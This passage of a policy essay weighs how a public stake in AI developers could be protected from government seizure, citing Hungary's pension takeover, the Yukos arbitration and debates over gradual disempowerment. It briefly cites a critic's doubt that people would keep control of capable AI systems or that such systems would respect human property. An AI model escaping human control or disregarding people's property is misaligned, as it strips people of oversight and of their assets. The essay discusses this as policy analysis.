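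Amending the US Constitution normally takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and the approval of 38 states. A clause protecting the public's AI shares would therefore be extremely hard to add, but once it was added, any 13 states could block its repeal. A state constitution is easier to amend, though it can't override a federal law.

Hungary shows that a constitution and millions of private owners can both fail to protect assets from a government. About 3 million Hungarians had savings in private pension funds in 2010, when a party won enough seats to change the constitution by itself. Parliament limited the Constitutional Court's power to review laws on taxes and the budget. The government then told savers to move their money to the state or lose the right to earn any further state pension. About 97% of them moved it, and the state gained roughly $14 billion.

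The Hungarian government could make keeping the accounts more expensive than giving them up, so it didn't need to confiscate them openly. An American government could similarly offer each adult a yearly payment in exchange for their AI shares. Many would reasonably accept, but a later Congress could then repeal the payment. Putting the shares in a trust that forbids individual exchanges would prevent this, though it would also stop people from accepting a good offer.

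Holding shares abroad gives them only limited protection. A Swiss custodian's records show who is entitled to the shares, but the shares themselves are on a register governed by American law. If Congress ordered a Texas company to cancel them, the Swiss records wouldn't restore them. The foreign country could also freeze the shares itself. European governments have frozen about €200 billion of Russian central bank assets since 2022, most of them at a securities depository in Belgium.

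But a foreign holder may have better remedies. Russia broke up the oil company Yukos in the 2000s through huge tax claims and forced sales. Its main shareholders held their shares through companies in Cyprus and on the Isle of Man, so they could use an investment treaty to take Russia to arbitration. They won about $50 billion in 2014, and the Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's final appeal in October 2025. Russia still hadn't paid, and the shareholders were trying to seize its property in other countries.

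Such a treaty might not protect a trust for Americans, since many treaties exclude shell companies controlled by citizens of the accused country. It might be more practical to give the public part of its stake as shares in a developer's foreign subsidiaries, if those subsidiaries owned data centres or important patents. A hostile American government couldn't cancel these shares by changing an American register. The developer could still move the subsidiaries' business elsewhere, so the public would need the same protections against insider deals in every country.

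A public AI fund could protect the public from a law aimed at one company by gradually selling its AI shares and buying shares and bonds around the world. Norway invests its oil fund entirely abroad, partly so that its savings don't depend on its own economy.

Suppose the public sells half of its $40 billion stake today and invests the money at 7% a year. After 15 years, that investment is worth about $55 billion. If the developer has become ten times as valuable, the other half of the stake is worth $200 billion, so the public has $255 billion in total, compared with $400 billion if it had sold nothing. If the government has cancelled the public's shares in the developer, the public still has the $55 billion instead of nothing.

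If the developer succeeds, selling half the shares gives a better average outcome when the chance of cancellation is above about 72%. But the developer might also fail, and people who have lost their wages need the first $55 billion more than the last $145 billion. Selling perhaps a quarter therefore seems sensible even if cancellation is fairly unlikely. Selling everything would leave the public with little protection if a developer captured much of the world's income, which is the outcome that worries the public most.

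### Would shares matter if nobody needed workers?

Governments have usually depended on large numbers of people to work, pay taxes and serve in armies. Some writers think property rights will lose their force if AI removes that dependence.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people partly because they can't run without them. As AI systems replace workers, officials and soldiers, governments lose a reason to respond to what people want. People could lose their influence this way even if no AI system tried to seize power. Voting and ownership might formally continue but have less and less effect.

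Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a related argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). The rulers of some oil-rich states can live on oil revenue instead of taxing productive workers, so they neglect their people. Drago and Laine expect AI to give many governments and companies the same incentive.

AI could greatly reduce the tax revenue the US government would risk by seizing the public's shares. The federal government collected about $4.1 trillion in individual income and payroll taxes in 2024, mostly from wages. If it seized a public stake worth $400 billion, and the resulting strikes and protests cut that revenue by 10%, it would lose about $410 billion in a year, more than the stake was worth. If AI had already reduced those taxes by 90%, the same 10% cut would be only about $41 billion a year. Strikes would also be less likely because fewer people would have jobs.

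In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel mostly assume that property rights survive, and worry about who will own the property. If machines can do all the work, nearly all income goes to people who own capital, and those who save the most grow richer relative to everyone else. Trammell and Patel suggest AI could make fortunes last longer by preventing the wars and upheavals that used to break them up. Their preferred remedy is a steeply progressive tax on capital, with countries cooperating so that owners can't avoid it by moving their capital abroad.

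Their argument also implies that the public could lose its influence even if everyone respects its stake. Suppose all capital earns 7% a year. The public owns 5% of it and spends enough of the return that its holding grows by only 2% a year, while private owners reinvest everything. After 50 years, the public would own about 0.5% of all capital. It would be richer than before, but its influence over companies and governments would have almost disappeared. To keep its influence, a public fund has to reinvest much of its income or receive new shares.

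In his January 2026 reply, *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz doubted the essay's assumptions that people would keep control of AI systems capable of doing all the work and that those systems would go on respecting human property. In *AI and the Human Condition* (2026), the technology analyst Ben Thompson disputed a different assumption. He expects people to keep paying for things because other people made them, so human labour would retain some value.

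The economist Robin Hanson has long been more hopeful about property. Retired people keep their savings although nobody needs their work, and he expects the same institutions could protect humans in an economy run by machines. The most productive members of that economy would need laws and contracts to deal with one another, and robbing the humans would weaken that system.

This is a good reason to think property could outlast the need for labour. But pensioners vote, and most workers hope to become pensioners, so both have reasons to protect savings. The owners of a dominant developer wouldn't expect to become ordinary citizens with one or two shares. English landowners also relied on property law among themselves while they enclosed the commons. Hanson's argument is therefore strongest if robbing the public would make other owners fear for their own property, and much weaker if those owners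 can treat the public as a special case.

Shares could also replace some of the political power people lost as workers. A trust with $400 billion could spend 1% of it, or $4 billion, each year on lawyers, research and lobbying. That is about as much as all organisations together reported spending on federal lobbying in 2024. But if the trust owned 5% of the developer, the private owners would have 19 times as much to spend against it.
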